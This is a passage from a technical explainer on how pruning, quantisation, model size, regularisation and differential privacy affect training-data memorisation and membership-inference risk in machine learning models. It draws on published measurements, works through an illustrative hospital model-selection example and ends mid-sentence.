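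The evidence for the reduction in word-for-word copying is fairly strong because it appears in three model families, though one team made all the measurements. The reduction may not extend to membership inference. Raising the temperature reduced copying in these experiments, but Jagielski and colleagues found that lowering it made membership inference somewhat harder, so adjusting the temperature to prevent one kind of leakage may increase the other.

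### Pruning

Pruning deletes the weights that seem to matter least, often those closest to zero. The model usually loses some accuracy as a result, so developers then fine-tune the remaining weights, normally on the original training data.

Yuan and Zhang (2022), in *Membership Inference Attacks and Defenses in Neural Network Pruning*, followed this procedure with classifiers of images and of shopping, hospital and location records. They produced 255 pruned models by removing between 50% and 90% of the weights. When a pruned model was about as accurate as the original, membership inference was usually more successful against it than against the original. Heavy pruning sometimes reduced the risk, but it also reduced accuracy.

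The size of the increase is uncertain. The main comparison used a new, stronger attack on the pruned models and an older one on the originals, and the researchers ran each experiment only once. However, they also measured how much more confident each model was about its training records than about other records. This gap, which does not depend on the choice of attack, widened after pruning in most settings. The pruned models were also fine-tuned, while the originals received no matching extra training, so the experiment cannot show how much of the increase came from deleting weights and how much from further training on the same records.

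By contrast, *Pruning as a Defense* (2025) reports that language models reproduced less of their training data as pruning deleted a larger share of their weights. Pruning all layers together reduced copying most, but it also worsened perplexity more. Perplexity is a common measure of how well a model predicts text. It equals 2 raised to the average loss in bits per token, so a perplexity of 8 corresponds to the uncertainty of choosing among eight equally likely tokens.

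Choosing carefully what to delete limits the damage. *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories* (2026) describes removing redundant attention heads, the parts of a transformer that determine which earlier tokens influence a prediction. With GPT-2 XL, targeted removal left 473 memorised sequences and random removal left 330, but random removal also raised perplexity from 10 to 147, which made the model useless. Targeted removal preserved performance on the benchmark used to choose the heads, so it may have harmed other abilities more.

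Retraining probably accounts for part of the disagreement with the earlier study. Deleting weights damages whatever they helped to store, including rare passages, but the model can relearn these when it is fine-tuned on the original records. The two kinds of test also respond differently to the same damage. Suppose a model gives every token of a memorised 50-token passage a probability of 0.98, and pruning lowers this to 0.90. The chance that the model produces the whole passage falls from 36% to 0.5%. But encoding the passage still takes only 0.15 bits per token, compared with about 3 for ordinary text, so it remains easy to recognise as training data.

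None of these pruning experiments includes an ordinary model trained at the reduced size, so they show how pruning changes a model's leakage but not whether a pruned model leaks more than one that was small from the start.

### Quantisation

Quantisation keeps every weight but stores it in fewer bits. In the simplest version, the software divides the range of the weights into evenly spaced levels and rounds each weight to the nearest one. With *b* bits, the distance between levels is

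$$\Delta=\frac{w_{\max}-w_{\min}}{2^b-1}$$

If weights between −1 and 1 are rounded to evenly spaced values, the gap between adjacent values is 0.008 at 8 bits, 0.13 at 4 bits and 0.67 at 2 bits, where only four values remain.

The best-supported result for the three methods is that 8-bit quantisation removes almost no memorised content. The canary in the 600,000-weight network survived it, as did the facts in the invented biographies. *Bits and Memories* (Sasi, 2026) found the same for word-for-word extraction from the Pythia models. It ran the greedy test on published lists of passages that each model had memorised, with prefixes and suffixes of 32 tokens.

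| Model | Weights | Passages reproduced | Perplexity on the Pile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 160 million parameters | Unquantised | 75.6% | 12.27 |
| | 8-bit | 73.4% | 12.48 |
| | 4-bit | 29.4% | 17.33 |
| 410 million parameters | Unquantised | 83.4% | 8.88 |
| | 8-bit | 81.0% | 8.98 |
| | 4-bit | 22.8% | 15.35 |
| 1 billion parameters | Unquantised | 83.0% | 7.58 |
| | 8-bit | 82.6% | 7.60 |
| | 4-bit | 59.6% | 7.90 |

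With its weights stored at 4 bits, the largest model still reproduced 72% of the passages it had reproduced before, and it lost almost none of its general ability. With a different 4-bit method, which simply rounds the weights in small groups, it reproduced 60% of them.

Sasi concludes that the share of memorised text that survives rounding grows with model size, but the shares were 39% in the smallest model, 27% in the middle one and 72% in the largest. The damage from rounding fits these shares better than size does, because less text survived in the models whose perplexity rose more. Perplexity rose by 41% in the smallest model, 73% in the middle one and 4% in the largest. If still larger models also tolerate 4-bit rounding well, they will probably keep most of their memorised text, but results from three small models can't establish that.

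He also concludes that quantisation erases memorised text faster than it erases ability. The measurements tend to produce that result anyway, because an exact match requires 32 correct tokens in a row, while perplexity is an average over single tokens. The rates don't establish whether a quantised model leaks less than an ordinary model with the same file size, because he tested each model on its own list of passages.

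Membership inference on image classifiers follows a similar pattern down to 4 bits. Fu, Li and Wang (2026), in *Revisiting Privacy Risks in Quantized Deep Neural Networks*, tried eight attacks on six quantisation methods. For a classifier trained on CIFAR-100, the best attack was right 89.0% of the time at full precision and between 78.5% and 88.5% at 4 bits, depending on the method. The exception was MobileNetV2, a compact network. The attacks did little better than guessing on most of its 4-bit versions, because rounding had made the network about as uncertain on its training pictures as on new ones.

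At 2 bits, most attacks on the CIFAR-100 classifier performed close to chance. But two of the methods used to shrink the classifier left it with about 1% accuracy on its own training pictures, which is chance level for 100 classes.

In *Bits for Privacy*, Zhang, Qu and colleagues (2025) found a less drastic trade-off, probably because they rounded only the weights, whereas Fu and colleagues also rounded the signals passing between layers. On CIFAR-100, LiRA with a false-positive rate of 0.1% identified 37.7% of members at full precision and 22.0% after 2-bit rounding with AdaRound. When each weight could take only three values (1.58 bits), the attack identified 0.3% of members, and the classifier's accuracy fell from 70.2% to 62.4%.

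That is a reduction of more than 99% in detected members, with a loss of 8 percentage points in accuracy, and it is the best result for shrinking in any of these experiments. However, the result did not hold reliably across methods. BRECQ, a method that rounds blocks of layers together, kept accuracy at 67.6%, but over 100 runs its models fell into two clusters, one of which leaked considerably more.

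Extreme rounding seems to protect records by disturbing what the weights had stored, not by leaving too little space for it. The classifier, a ResNet-18, has about 11 million weights, which can hold about 17 million bits even at 1.58 bits each. The labels of its 25,000 training pictures amount to only 166,000 bits.

Releasing a compressed model alongside the original can increase leakage. *On the Relationship between Model Quantization and Model Inversion Attacks* (2026) cites a finding from an earlier project, CompLeak, that combining information from the original and compressed models can strengthen membership inference. This is consistent with the data processing inequality, because an attacker who can only query the original does not have all the information in its weights, and the compressed copy may reveal some of the rest.

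Quantisation can also undo "unlearning", which is further training meant to remove particular content from a finished model. Sasi cites work from 2024 in which quantising a model after unlearning brought back the supposedly removed knowledge. This probably happens because unlearning changes many weights only slightly, so rounding gives them the same values they would have had without unlearning.

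## Choosing a model size: accuracy against leakage

A developer who has trained a model in several sizes, or shrunk one in several ways, has to weigh each version's accuracy, measured leakage and running cost when deciding which to release. The smallest model that does the job sometimes leaks least, but other factors often affect leakage enough that a larger model leaks less.

### The frontier

One candidate model dominates another if it is at least as accurate, leaks no more, and is strictly better on at least one of the two. Cost aside, nobody has a reason to release a dominated model. The candidates that no other dominates form the Pareto frontier, where a more accurate model always leaks more.

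Carlini and colleagues provide a good set of candidates, because all nine have the same size. They trained networks of different designs, each with about 620,000 weights, on the Penn Treebank with a canary inserted, and measured the canary's exposure. (A GRU is a close relative of the LSTM. CNNs and WaveNets predict each character from a window of earlier ones instead of carrying a running memory.)

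| Design | Layers | Test loss | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRU | 1 | 1.18 | 36 |
| GRU | 2 | 1.18 | 37 |
| LSTM | 1 | 1.17 | 38 |
| LSTM | 2 | 1.16 | 35 |
| CNN | 1 | 1.29 | 24 |
| CNN | 2 | 1.28 | 19 |
| CNN | 4 | 1.25 | 22 |
| WaveNet | 2 | 1.24 | 18 |
| WaveNet | 4 | 1.25 | 20 |

Only two of the nine models are on the frontier. The two-layer LSTM has a lower loss and a lower exposure than the other LSTM and both GRUs, and the two-layer WaveNet has a lower loss and a lower exposure than the remaining four. These two models have the same number of weights, so you can't use size to choose between them.

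The choice between the two models depends on what a leak would let an attacker do. If the canary had nine random digits, as in most of these experiments, an exposure of 35 means that an attacker can extract it. An exposure of 18, the WaveNet's, puts it roughly 4,000th in the model's list of a billion candidates. If the secret is a number that a bank checks, and the bank blocks the account after three wrong guesses, the WaveNet gives reasonable protection, with a loss about 7% higher. If an attacker can check guesses freely, trying 4,000 of them is easy, and neither model is fit for release.

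The choice therefore comes down to

$$\text{maximise } A(m)\quad\text{subject to}\quad L(m)\le \ell$$

where *A*(*m*) is the accuracy of candidate *m*, *L*(*m*) its measured leakage and ℓ the most leakage that the developer can accept. The limit ℓ depends on the records. Song lyrics and HIV test results call for different limits even when the same model has memorised both equally well. The number of weights matters for the running cost, and otherwise only through its effect on *A* and *L*.

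### Size against batch size

To measure that effect, Carlini and colleagues varied an LSTM's size and batch size, the number of examples in each training batch. They trained ten models for each combination and averaged the exposures. Part of their table follows.

| Batch size | 50 units | 100 units | 150 units | 200 units | 250 units |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1.7 | 4.3 | 6.9 | 9.0 | 6.4 |
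| 64 | 4.8 | 11.7 | 19.2 | 18.9 | 21.3 |
| 128 | 9.9 | 14.0 | 25.9 | 32.5 | 35.4 |
| 512 | 14.2 | 21.8 | 30.8 | 26.0 | 26.0 |
| 1,024 | 15.7 | 23.2 | 26.7 | 27.0 | 24.4 |

At a batch size of 128, exposure rises from 9.9 to 35.4 as the network grows from 50 units to 250. The number of weights in an LSTM grows roughly with the square of its units, so the largest network has about 20 times as many weights as the smallest. Taken alone, this row would suggest that model size determines exposure.

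The last column shows that exposure also depends on batch size. In the 250-unit network, exposure ranges from 6.4 to 35.4 when only the batch size changes, and the lowest value is well below the 15.7 that the 50-unit network reached with batches of 1,024. With the two largest batch sizes, exposure peaks at 150 or 200 units and then falls as the network grows.

Within a column, the models reached almost the same test loss, so the networks trained with small batches leaked less without losing accuracy. But small batches give a graphics processor little to do in parallel, and Carlini and colleagues warn that training with them can be prohibitively slow. They connect the result with earlier work in which small batches helped models to generalise, but they do not establish why batch size affects leakage.

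They also trained many versions of a stronger, word-level model on WikiText-103, about 500 megabytes of Wikipedia articles. This time the canary was eight random words from a vocabulary of 267,735, and it occurred five times in the data. Extraction should therefore become possible at an exposure of about 144. The most accurate model exceeded that. Other versions predicted new text nearly as well but had memorised the canary far less.

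Across all the versions, utility and memorisation were only weakly correlated (*r* = −0.32, with utility measured by perplexity, which is lower for better models), and the correlation accounts for only a tenth of the variation. Carlini and colleagues attribute its weakness partly to the many settings that produced poor models, so the link may be stronger among models good enough to release. Even among those, a developer who had tried only one group of settings could easily have released a dominated model.

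### What theory proves about extra parameters

Experiments like these cannot show whether extra parameters are harmful in themselves. *Parameters or Privacy* (Tan, Mason and colleagues, 2022) proved that they can be, for linear regression under rather special conditions. Each of *n* records has a large number *D* of independent features that follow a bell curve. Its target is a weighted sum of those features plus random noise. The model uses *p* of the features, with one parameter for each. Because *p* is larger than *n*, many settings of the parameters fit the training data perfectly, and the model uses the one with the smallest weights.

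The attacker knows a person's features, the model's prediction for that person and the statistics of the set-up, but not the true target. Membership advantage measures the attack's success. It is the detection rate minus the false-positive rate, so it is 0 for guessing and 1 for a perfect attack.

The attack works because the model treats the two groups differently. For a member it reproduces the target exactly, noise included, so predictions for members vary as much as the targets do. Predictions for outsiders shrink towards zero as parameters are added. When *D* is much larger than *p*, the formulas in the theorem reduce to

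$$\frac{\text{variance of predictions for outsiders}}{\text{variance of predictions for members}}\approx\frac{1}{\gamma-1},\qquad \gamma=\frac pn$$

With two parameters per record, the variances are equal and the attack fails. With more than two, the attacker answers "member" whenever the prediction is far enough from zero. The best possible advantage is about 0.32 with five parameters per record, 0.48 with ten and 0.80 with a hundred.

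Removing parameters does protect people in this setting, but Tan and colleagues found that keeping all the parameters and adding random noise to the predictions for outsiders gave essentially the same trade-off between accuracy and leakage. Ridge regularisation, a penalty on large weights that usually discourages overfitting, made the attack easier when parameters greatly outnumbered records, because it shrank the predictions for outsiders more than those for members.

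The theorem describes a model that is hardly worth using. In most of the paper's graphs the noise is as strong as the signal. The paper's error formula then gives a test error above 2, which is the error of a model that always predicts zero, whenever the model has appreciably more parameters than records. The theorem proves that test error can fall while membership inference gets easier. This is a real trade-off, but the theorem does not show that a useful model has to make it. It also requires *p* > *n*, so it does not cover language models in pretraining, which process far more tokens than they have weights. The nearest practical case is a large model fine-tuned on a small dataset.

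### How regularisation can remove the trade-off

Later the same year, Tan, LeJeune and colleagues (2022), in *A Blessing of Dimensionality in Membership Inference through Regularization*, reached a more hopeful result by adjusting network width and regularisation together. Regularisation is any technique that keeps a model from fitting its training data too closely, and one of the simplest is to stop training early. The researchers trained networks of different widths to classify shopping records and pictures and to translate sentences, then attacked them with loss thresholds set separately for each record.

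Most developers would stop training each network at its best validation accuracy. At that point, wider networks were more accurate but leaked more. When training instead stopped as soon as the attack reached a fixed level of success, wider networks trained for fewer passes over the data but were still more accurate than narrow ones. At a fixed test error, wider networks leaked less. For both the pictures and the shopping records, wide networks had a better trade-off between accuracy and leakage, at least at the low error rates that matter in practice.

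Their explanation is that wide networks learn the general structure of the data even faster than they memorise its records. This fits Song and Ye's measurements of how quickly small transformers learn a rule and memorise examples. The attack kept improving for some time after test error had stopped falling, so training past that point can increase leakage without reducing test error.

They also reproduced the effect in theory for yes-or-no classification with a linear model. In this setting, the data have a few informative features and many weak ones, which can absorb noise in the training labels without spoiling predictions for new cases. But the strength of the ridge penalty has to change with the size of the model. They proved that with any fixed penalty, even a crude attack that uses one threshold for everybody becomes perfect as the number of parameters per record grows without limit.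 They do not claim the benefit is universal, and they advise against relying on early stopping alone.

That advice is sound, because their measure is an average over ordinary records. Carlini and colleagues had already tested whether regularisation reduces memorisation of a canary. Weight decay, which like ridge penalises large weights, reduced overtraining on a small part of the Penn Treebank but had no effect on exposure. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, also did not significantly reduce memorisation at any dropout rate that preserved accuracy.

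Whether a technique works can also depend on the data. In *Mitigating Memorization in Language Models*, Sakarvadia, Ajith and colleagues (2024) trained four-layer transformers on number sequences, some of which they had corrupted with random errors. The ordinary model reproduced 34.7% of the corrupted sequences. With spectral regularisation, a penalty that makes a network less sensitive to small changes in its input, a model of the same size reproduced 0.05%, and its accuracy fell only from 97.0% to 96.8%. On Wikipedia text, however, memorisation of corrupted passages rose from 13.1% to 16.5% with the same technique, so a developer who reuses a setting that worked elsewhere still needs to measure memorisation.

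### The rates that developers report

Few developers publish both leakage and accuracy for the same family of models, but Google does for Gemma, its open-weight language models. The *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) describes a test on a large sample of training text, using the usual 50-token prefix and 50-token suffix. The models with 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters memorised text at nearly the same rate, and the 1-billion-parameter model memorised less. Accuracy changed much more over the same range.

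| Gemma 3 model | SimpleQA (short factual questions) | Global MMLU-Lite (exam questions in many languages) | MATH (competition problems) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 2.2 | 34.2 | 48.0 |
| 4 billion | 4.0 | 54.5 | 75.6 |
| 12 billion | 6.3 | 69.5 | 83.8 |
| 27 billion | 10.0 | 75.1 | 89.0 |

Choosing the 4-billion-parameter model over the largest for privacy would reduce copying only marginally, while lowering the score on multilingual questions by 20 points and the score on factual questions by more than half. Copying increases much less with model size in this family than in older ones, where extraction grew steadily, and the report does not explain why.

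Architecture and training seem to have mattered more than the number of weights. All the Gemma 3 models memorised far less than their predecessors, and *VaultGemma* (2025) attributes the decline across generations to changes in both. *Gemini 2.5* (2025) reports a similar decline among Google's larger commercial models. The VaultGemma model has a billion parameters, like the smallest Gemma 3, but Google trained it with differential privacy, and the same kind of test detected no memorisation. It scored 11.2 on TriviaQA, against 39.8 for the Gemma 3 model of the same size. The two models also differed in other ways, but they show how widely leakage and accuracy can vary at one size.

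A low average extraction rate can still mean a lot of text. Cooper and Grimmelmann cite the 65-billion-parameter Llama model, for which a rate of 0.789% corresponded to 2,934,762 different 50-token sequences. Google's automatic scan found no personal information in the text that the Gemma 3 models had memorised. This is reassuring about typical web pages, but the test sampled the training data evenly and did not search for the most exposed records.

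The *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026), which covers the newest generation, mentions filtering the training data to remove certain personal information and reduce recitation, but gives no measurement of the result for any model size. Developers who build on these models have to measure leakage themselves.

Outside Google, *Memorization Dynamics of Fill-in-the-Middle Pretraining* (2026) compares Llama 3.2 models with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters, trained under the same conditions. The smaller models did worse on standard tasks and reproduced less training text. They copied text exactly too rarely for a stable comparison, so the paper measures partial overlap with the original. Lower accuracy with less leakage is the trade-off to expect when models of different sizes are trained the same way.

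### Who pays for a smaller model

Smaller models lose much more accuracy on some tasks than on others, which an average score doesn't show. In the Gemma 4 family, the smallest model scored 94.6 on IFEval, a test of following simple instructions, and the largest, with 31 billion parameters, scored 98.9. The two might be hard to tell apart when drafting routine letters. On medical questions with images, the smallest scored 23.5 and the largest 61.3. They scored 15.4 and 52.9 on translating from English into Kalamang, a language of New Guinea with very few speakers, with half a grammar book in the prompt.

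Feldman's long-tail argument gives one reason to expect a small or heavily regularised model to lose accuracy first on the rare cases that it could get right only by memorising. This affects patients with unusual conditions, speakers of small languages and anyone else whom the training data barely cover. Their records are often also the most exposed, so the people who benefit most from reduced leakage may also lose the most accuracy.

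Part of the accuracy loss from using a smaller model is avoidable. The smallest Gemma 4 roughly matches the previous year's 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3, according to the *Gemma 4 Technical Report*, although the new model reasons step by step before it answers. A model can also look up some facts instead of storing them. On Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert questions, a search tool raised the score of the 26-billion-parameter Gemma 4 from 8.7 to 17.2.

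The size in a product's name may also understate the size that matters for leakage. The smallest Gemma 4 model is called E2B, for an "effective" 2.3 billion parameters, but it has about 5 billion in total. Much of the difference is in embedding tables, which can also store facts. The 26-billion-parameter model uses only 3.8 billion parameters for each token. For both models, the total is the better guide to capacity.

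### A worked choice

The figures in this example are invented. A hospital group fine-tunes language models on 100,000 discharge letters to suggest a diagnosis code for each new letter. It needs at least 90% of the codes to be right. Before training, it adds 2,000 canary letters, each with a random six-digit patient number, and it will accept a model only if an attacker can recover at most 1% of those numbers. One letter in twenty concerns a rare condition.

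| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 1 billion | 8 billion | 8 billion |
| End of training | Best validation accuracy | Earlier | Best validation accuracy |
| Running cost per 1,000 letters | £0.20 | £1.00 | £1.00 |
| Correct codes, all letters | 87% | 92% | 94% |
| Correct codes, rare conditions | 52% | 74% | 81% |
| Canaries recovered from the weights | 2.5% | 0.4% | 6.0% |
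| Canaries recovered through the service | 0.3% | 0.05% | 0.5% |

Suppose first that the group wants to publish the weights so that other hospitals can use the model. Model B is more accurate than Model A and leaks less, even though it has eight times as many parameters. Model C is the most accurate, but it leaks six times as much as the limit allows, so the group should publish Model B.

Now suppose the group keeps the weights private and offers registered clinicians a service that returns only text, not probabilities, and caps the number of queries. All three models now meet the leakage limit. Model A still misses the required accuracy, so the choice is between the other two, and Model C is more accurate by two points overall. Its advantage is seven points for patients with rare conditions and less than two for everyone else.

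The same weights can produce such different leakage figures because extraction depends on how many attempts the attacker can make. If a model gives the right number with a probability of one in 2,000, an attacker who can try 1,000 times has a 39% chance of seeing it, and one who can try 20 times has a 1% chance. Someone with the weights can read the probabilities directly and search them without a query limit. *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (2024) reports an extraction rate for Pythia with 2.8 billion parameters of 1.3% when the model gives its single most probable answer and up to 9.04% with repeated sampling. The gap between the two methods was wider for larger models, so a cap on queries may help more with a large model than with a small one. The cap has to apply across accounts, because an attacker could otherwise get around it by registering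 several times.

Model C's measured rate of 0.5% is based on 10 canaries out of 2,000, so it is subject to chance. The 95% confidence interval for the true rate extends to about 0.9%, just inside the limit. With 1,000 canaries and the same measured rate, the interval would have extended to about 1.2%, and the group could not have been confident that the model passed.

A lower accuracy requirement would change the answer again. If 85% were enough, Model A would be a sensible choice for the service. It leaks six times as much as Model B, but the group would know from measurement that this leakage is tolerable and that the running cost is a fifth as high.

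The case for Model C holds only while the weights stay private. If someone steals the file or a later manager publishes it, the relevant leakage figure rises from 0.5% to 6%, and nobody can recall a copy once it is out. A group that doubts it can guard the file for years might reasonably run Model B even behind the service, giving up two points of accuracy to stay within the limit whatever happens to the weights.

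## Limiting leakage at any size: differential privacy and pre-release tests

The hospital group in the last example chose a model by attacking the candidates and counting what leaked. That count covers only the attacks the group tried. Differential privacy, which Cynthia Dwork and colleagues introduced in 2006, limits leakage for every record and against every attack, including attacks that nobody has invented yet. It is a property of the training procedure and is possible for a model of any size.

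### A limit for every record

Training involves chance, in the starting weights and the choice of batches, so the same data can produce many different models. Take two datasets, *D* and *D*′, that are identical except that one of them contains an extra record. A training procedure *A* is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set *S* of possible models,

$$\Pr[A(D)\in S]\le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[A(D')\in S]+\delta$$

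When the privacy budget, ε, is small, adding or removing one record barely changes the probability of any outcome. δ is a tiny allowance for exceptions. Carlini and colleagues give an ε of 1, with δ below one divided by the number of records, as a typical choice for strong privacy.

A limit on membership inference follows directly. Let *S* be all the models that would lead an attacker to conclude that the record was in the training data. If it was, the probability that training produces a model in *S* is the attack's true-positive rate (the detection rate of the earlier sections). If it was not, that probability is the false-positive rate. So

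$$\text{TPR}\le e^{\varepsilon}\,\text{FPR}+\delta$$

If a model is trained with differential privacy at ε = 2 and a negligible δ, an attack that wrongly flags 1% of non-members can correctly flag at most 7.4% of members. The learned attack on fine-tuned transformers flagged 37.5% of members at the same false-positive rate, but those models were trained without differential privacy.

The same reasoning applies to extraction. Let *S* be the set of models from which a burglar, allowed one guess, gets the right key-safe code for 14 Alder Row. The chance of this is one in a million if the line with the code is left out of the training data. When ε is 2, including the line can raise that chance to at most 7.4 in a million, plus δ.

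These formulas don't include the number of weights. They apply to each record, however unusual, unlike a limit on the total that a model can memorise. *Differentially Private Subspace Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) explains that further computation on the output can't weaken the guarantee, as long as that computation doesn't use the data again. A developer can therefore quantise the model or publish its weights without weakening the guarantee.

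An ε of 2 still allows some leakage. An attacker's odds that a patient was in the data can rise by a factor of 7.4, so an attacker who starts out 50% sure could end up 88% sure. Differential privacy also doesn't prevent inferences from general patterns. If a model learns that doctors prescribe a certain drug for only one disease, it can reveal the disease of anyone known to take the drug, whether or not that person's file was in the data.

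### Copies and the choice of unit

The definition compares datasets that differ in one record. If a record appears *k* times, removing all its copies takes *k* steps, and each step can change the probabilities by a factor of *e*^ε, for a total factor of *e*^(*k*ε). So *k* copies weaken a guarantee of ε to about *k*ε (δ grows as well). With an ε of 2 and three copies, the factor is 403, and the guarantee no longer rules out an attack that identifies nearly every member at a false-positive rate of 1%. Deduplication therefore matters even for a developer who trains with differential privacy.

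The same thing happens when one person contributes many records or when a long document takes up several training sequences. In *Scaling Laws for Differentially Private Language Models*, McKenna, Huang and colleagues (2025) warn that developers have to choose the unit of protection carefully, and that user data may need a guarantee for each user. In that case, "one record" in the definition means everything one person contributed.

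### Clipping, noise and accounting

The standard way to train a neural network with differential privacy is DP-SGD, a modified form of ordinary training. At each step, the software draws a random batch, giving every record the same small chance of being included. It then computes a separate gradient for each record in the batch. The gradient is a list with one number per weight, and it gives the direction in which to shift the weights to lower the loss on that record.

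Ordinary training averages these gradients and applies the result. DP-SGD first clips each gradient, scaling it down to a fixed limit if its length (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) is above that limit. Without clipping, an unpredictable record, such as the line with the key-safe code, would change the weights much more than a typical sentence does.

The software then adds up the clipped gradients, adds random noise to the total for every weight, and divides by the batch size *B*:

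$$\tilde g=\frac1B\left(\sum_{i=1}^{B}\text{clip}(g_i)+\sigma\,z\right)$$

Here *z* is a list of independent random numbers from a standard bell curve, one for each weight, and σ sets the strength of the noise relative to a clipping limit of 1. One record can change the sum by a length of at most 1, in a single direction. The noise in any one direction has a standard deviation of σ however many weights the model has, so the privacy guarantee doesn't depend on the model's size.

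Every training step uses up part of the privacy budget, so the last task is to calculate the total. Adding up the ε of each step gives a valid limit, but usually a needlessly large one. Specialised accounting software calculates a tighter limit by taking into account that an attacker doesn't know which batches contained the record.

Carlini and colleagues tried this method on their small Penn Treebank network in 2018, with one canary in the data. The table compares the ordinary network with six private ones trained using the same kind of optimiser.

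| Privacy budget ε | Test loss | Estimated exposure |
|---|---|---|
| No privacy | 1.17 | 31.0 |
| 1,000,000,000 | 1.26 | 2.8 |
| 200,000,000 | 1.32 | 3.2 |
| 89 | 1.34 | 2.1 |
| 5.26 | 1.41 | 1.8 |
| 1.21 | 1.59 | 2.3 |
| 0.65 | 1.69 | 1.1 |

Private training reduced exposure from 31, where extraction succeeded, to between 1 and 3, close to the median of 1 for a canary that was never in the data. The most accurate private network had a loss about 8% higher than the ordinary one (the paper rounds this to 10%), but its ε was a billion, which is too large to guarantee any privacy. At an ε of 1.21, which gives real protection, the loss was 36% higher. Private training also took 10 to 100 times as long.

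The low exposures at huge values of ε suggest that clipping and a little noise are enough to stop a network from memorising a canary of this kind. Carlini and colleagues also point out that ε is only an upper limit on leakage, and often a loose one. Still, a developer who uses a huge ε is relying on the canary test, because the mathematical guarantee is then too weak to rule out leakage.

### Why private models are usually small

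The number of weights doesn't affect the guarantee, but it does affect accuracy, because training adds noise to the gradient for every weight. For *M* weights, the noise has a length of about σ√*M*. Google's VaultGemma, the privately trained language model from the previous section, used a σ of 0.61 and batches of about 518,000 sequences. With a billion weights, the noise has a length of about 19,000, while the clipped gradients could add up to at most 518,000. With a trillion weights and the same settings, the noise would be longer than the largest possible sum of the gradients. In practice the gradients partly cancel, so noise becomes a problem well below a trillion weights.

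Larger batches reduce the effect of the noise, because the software adds it once per batch and then divides it by the batch size. But larger batches and larger models both take more computing power, so on a fixed computing budget, a model ten times smaller can train on batches ten times larger.

To find the best balance of model size, batch size and number of steps, McKenna and colleagues trained versions of BERT, a model that learns to fill in missing words, with 4.5 million to 778 million parameters at 18 levels of noise. They then fitted a function that predicts the loss for other combinations. The best model was usually at least ten times smaller with differential privacy than without it. For training that used 10²² arithmetic operations, for example, the best private model had about 100 million parameters, compared with about 10 billion for ordinary training.

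For ε between 1 and 10, the best ratio was typically between 1,000 and 100,000 training tokens per parameter, compared with the 20 usually recommended for ordinary training. More computing power eventually hardly helped. With data from 100 million people and an ε of 1, the gains levelled off at about 10²⁰ operations and a model of 114 million parameters. Further gains would have required more people's data or a larger ε.

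A small model trained on a lot of data is therefore often the right choice for private training, because it gives better accuracy at a given ε. ε sets the limit on leakage, whatever the model's size.

### Why larger pretrained models can do better

These results concern models that start from random weights. In private fine-tuning, larger models often do better. In 2022 Xuechen Li and colleagues found that larger pretrained language models outperformed smaller ones at the same ε, and Soham De and colleagues reported similar results for image classifiers.

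This is probably because a good pretrained model needs only a small adjustment, mostly in a few directions. Noise in the other directions does little harm because it hardly affects the model's output. If only 100 independent directions matter for the new task, the noise in them has a length of about 10σ, whether the model has a hundred million weights or ten billion. The larger model starts with more useful knowledge, and the noise may harm it no more than the smaller one.

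Training from scratch offers no such shortcut, because the model has to learn everything through noisy updates. Developers can also train only an adapter, so that the noise affects only the adapter's weights.

This approach protects only the fine-tuning data. *VaultGemma* warns that private fine-tuning does not protect personal information the model memorised in pretraining, and can create a false sense of security. The approach suits a hospital that fine-tunes a public model on its own letters, provided the hospital makes no privacy promises about the web pages in the original training data.

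### What VaultGemma guarantees and what it costs

For VaultGemma, Google applied the privacy method to pretraining itself. The developers adapted McKenna and colleagues' scaling laws to choose the training settings, and predicted the final loss to within 1%. They trained the billion-parameter model for 100,000 steps on the same 13-trillion-token dataset as Gemma 2. Counting repeated passes, the model was trained on about 53,000 tokens per parameter, which is within the recommended range.

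The guarantee is an ε of at most 2, with δ at most 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰, for each sequence of 1,024 tokens, not for a whole document or person. The developers sampled documents from some sources more often than others, up to seven times, and counted repeated sequences as separate units. For a document that appeared *k* = 7 times, the factor *e*^*k*ε is *e*¹⁴, or about 1.2 million, which is too large to guarantee any protection for a six-digit code. Copies of the document on other web pages would weaken the guarantee further.

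The test results are better than this worst case. The test mentioned earlier detected no memorisation in about a million samples of training text, even counting approximate copies with up to 10% of the text changed. Improvements in the training recipe cannot explain this result, because the developers used the older Gemma 2 design and recipe, which did produce detectable memorisation without differential privacy.

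The cost in ability was high. The developers describe VaultGemma as comparable to ordinary models from roughly five years earlier.

| Test | VaultGemma (1 billion) | GPT-2 (1.5 billion) | Gemma 3 (1 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-E (easy science questions) | 51.8 | 51.1 | 71.3 |
| HellaSwag (choosing how a passage continues) | 39.1 | 47.9 | 61.0 |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 11.2 | 6.0 | 39.8 |

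Newer work suggests that such scores miss some of the drawbacks of differential privacy. In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, on about 20,000 Wikipedia articles. These included 124 about AI, mostly on products and models that did not exist when GPT-J was trained. The researchers then had the model write articles on the same topics and checked the claims in them against the originals.

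After ordinary fine-tuning, 37.7% of the claims in the AI articles were correct, compared with 33.8% after private training at an ε of 16 and 31.6% at an ε of 8. The original model, which had never been trained on the articles, scored 32.9%, so private training at an ε of 8 seems to have taught it almost nothing about them. These differences are small, and the one at an ε of 16 was not statistically significant for these articles. But human judges found the same pattern in the better articles, where the source supported 54% of the ordinarily fine-tuned model's claims and 32% of those from the model trained at an ε of 16. VaultGemma also made more factual errors than the ordinary Gemma models.

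The private models often replaced rare facts with false ones rather than leaving them out. Ramesh and colleagues found that privacy noise spreads probability more evenly over the possible next tokens, which makes wrong answers more likely. Perplexity did not reveal the problem, because the private models often predicted the text at least as well as the ordinary one.

A fact had to recur several times before a private model learned it. This follows from the definition of differential privacy, which limits the effect of any single record. With an ε of 1, a model that would get a fact right 10% of the time without a particular record can get it right at most 27% of the time with it. Repetition loosens that limit for useful facts and secrets alike, so private training can't learn from a one-off record while keeping it confidential. According to Feldman's long-tail theory, an accurate model may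 have to memorise such records. Private fine-tuning did not noticeably damage GPT-J's recall of facts it had learned in pretraining, which is another reason to start from a model trained on public data.

### Testing a model before release

Most developers train without differential privacy, and even those who use it can make mistakes in the software or choose the wrong unit. Both groups need to test for leakage. Carlini and colleagues' procedure, with the controls that later researchers added, works as follows:

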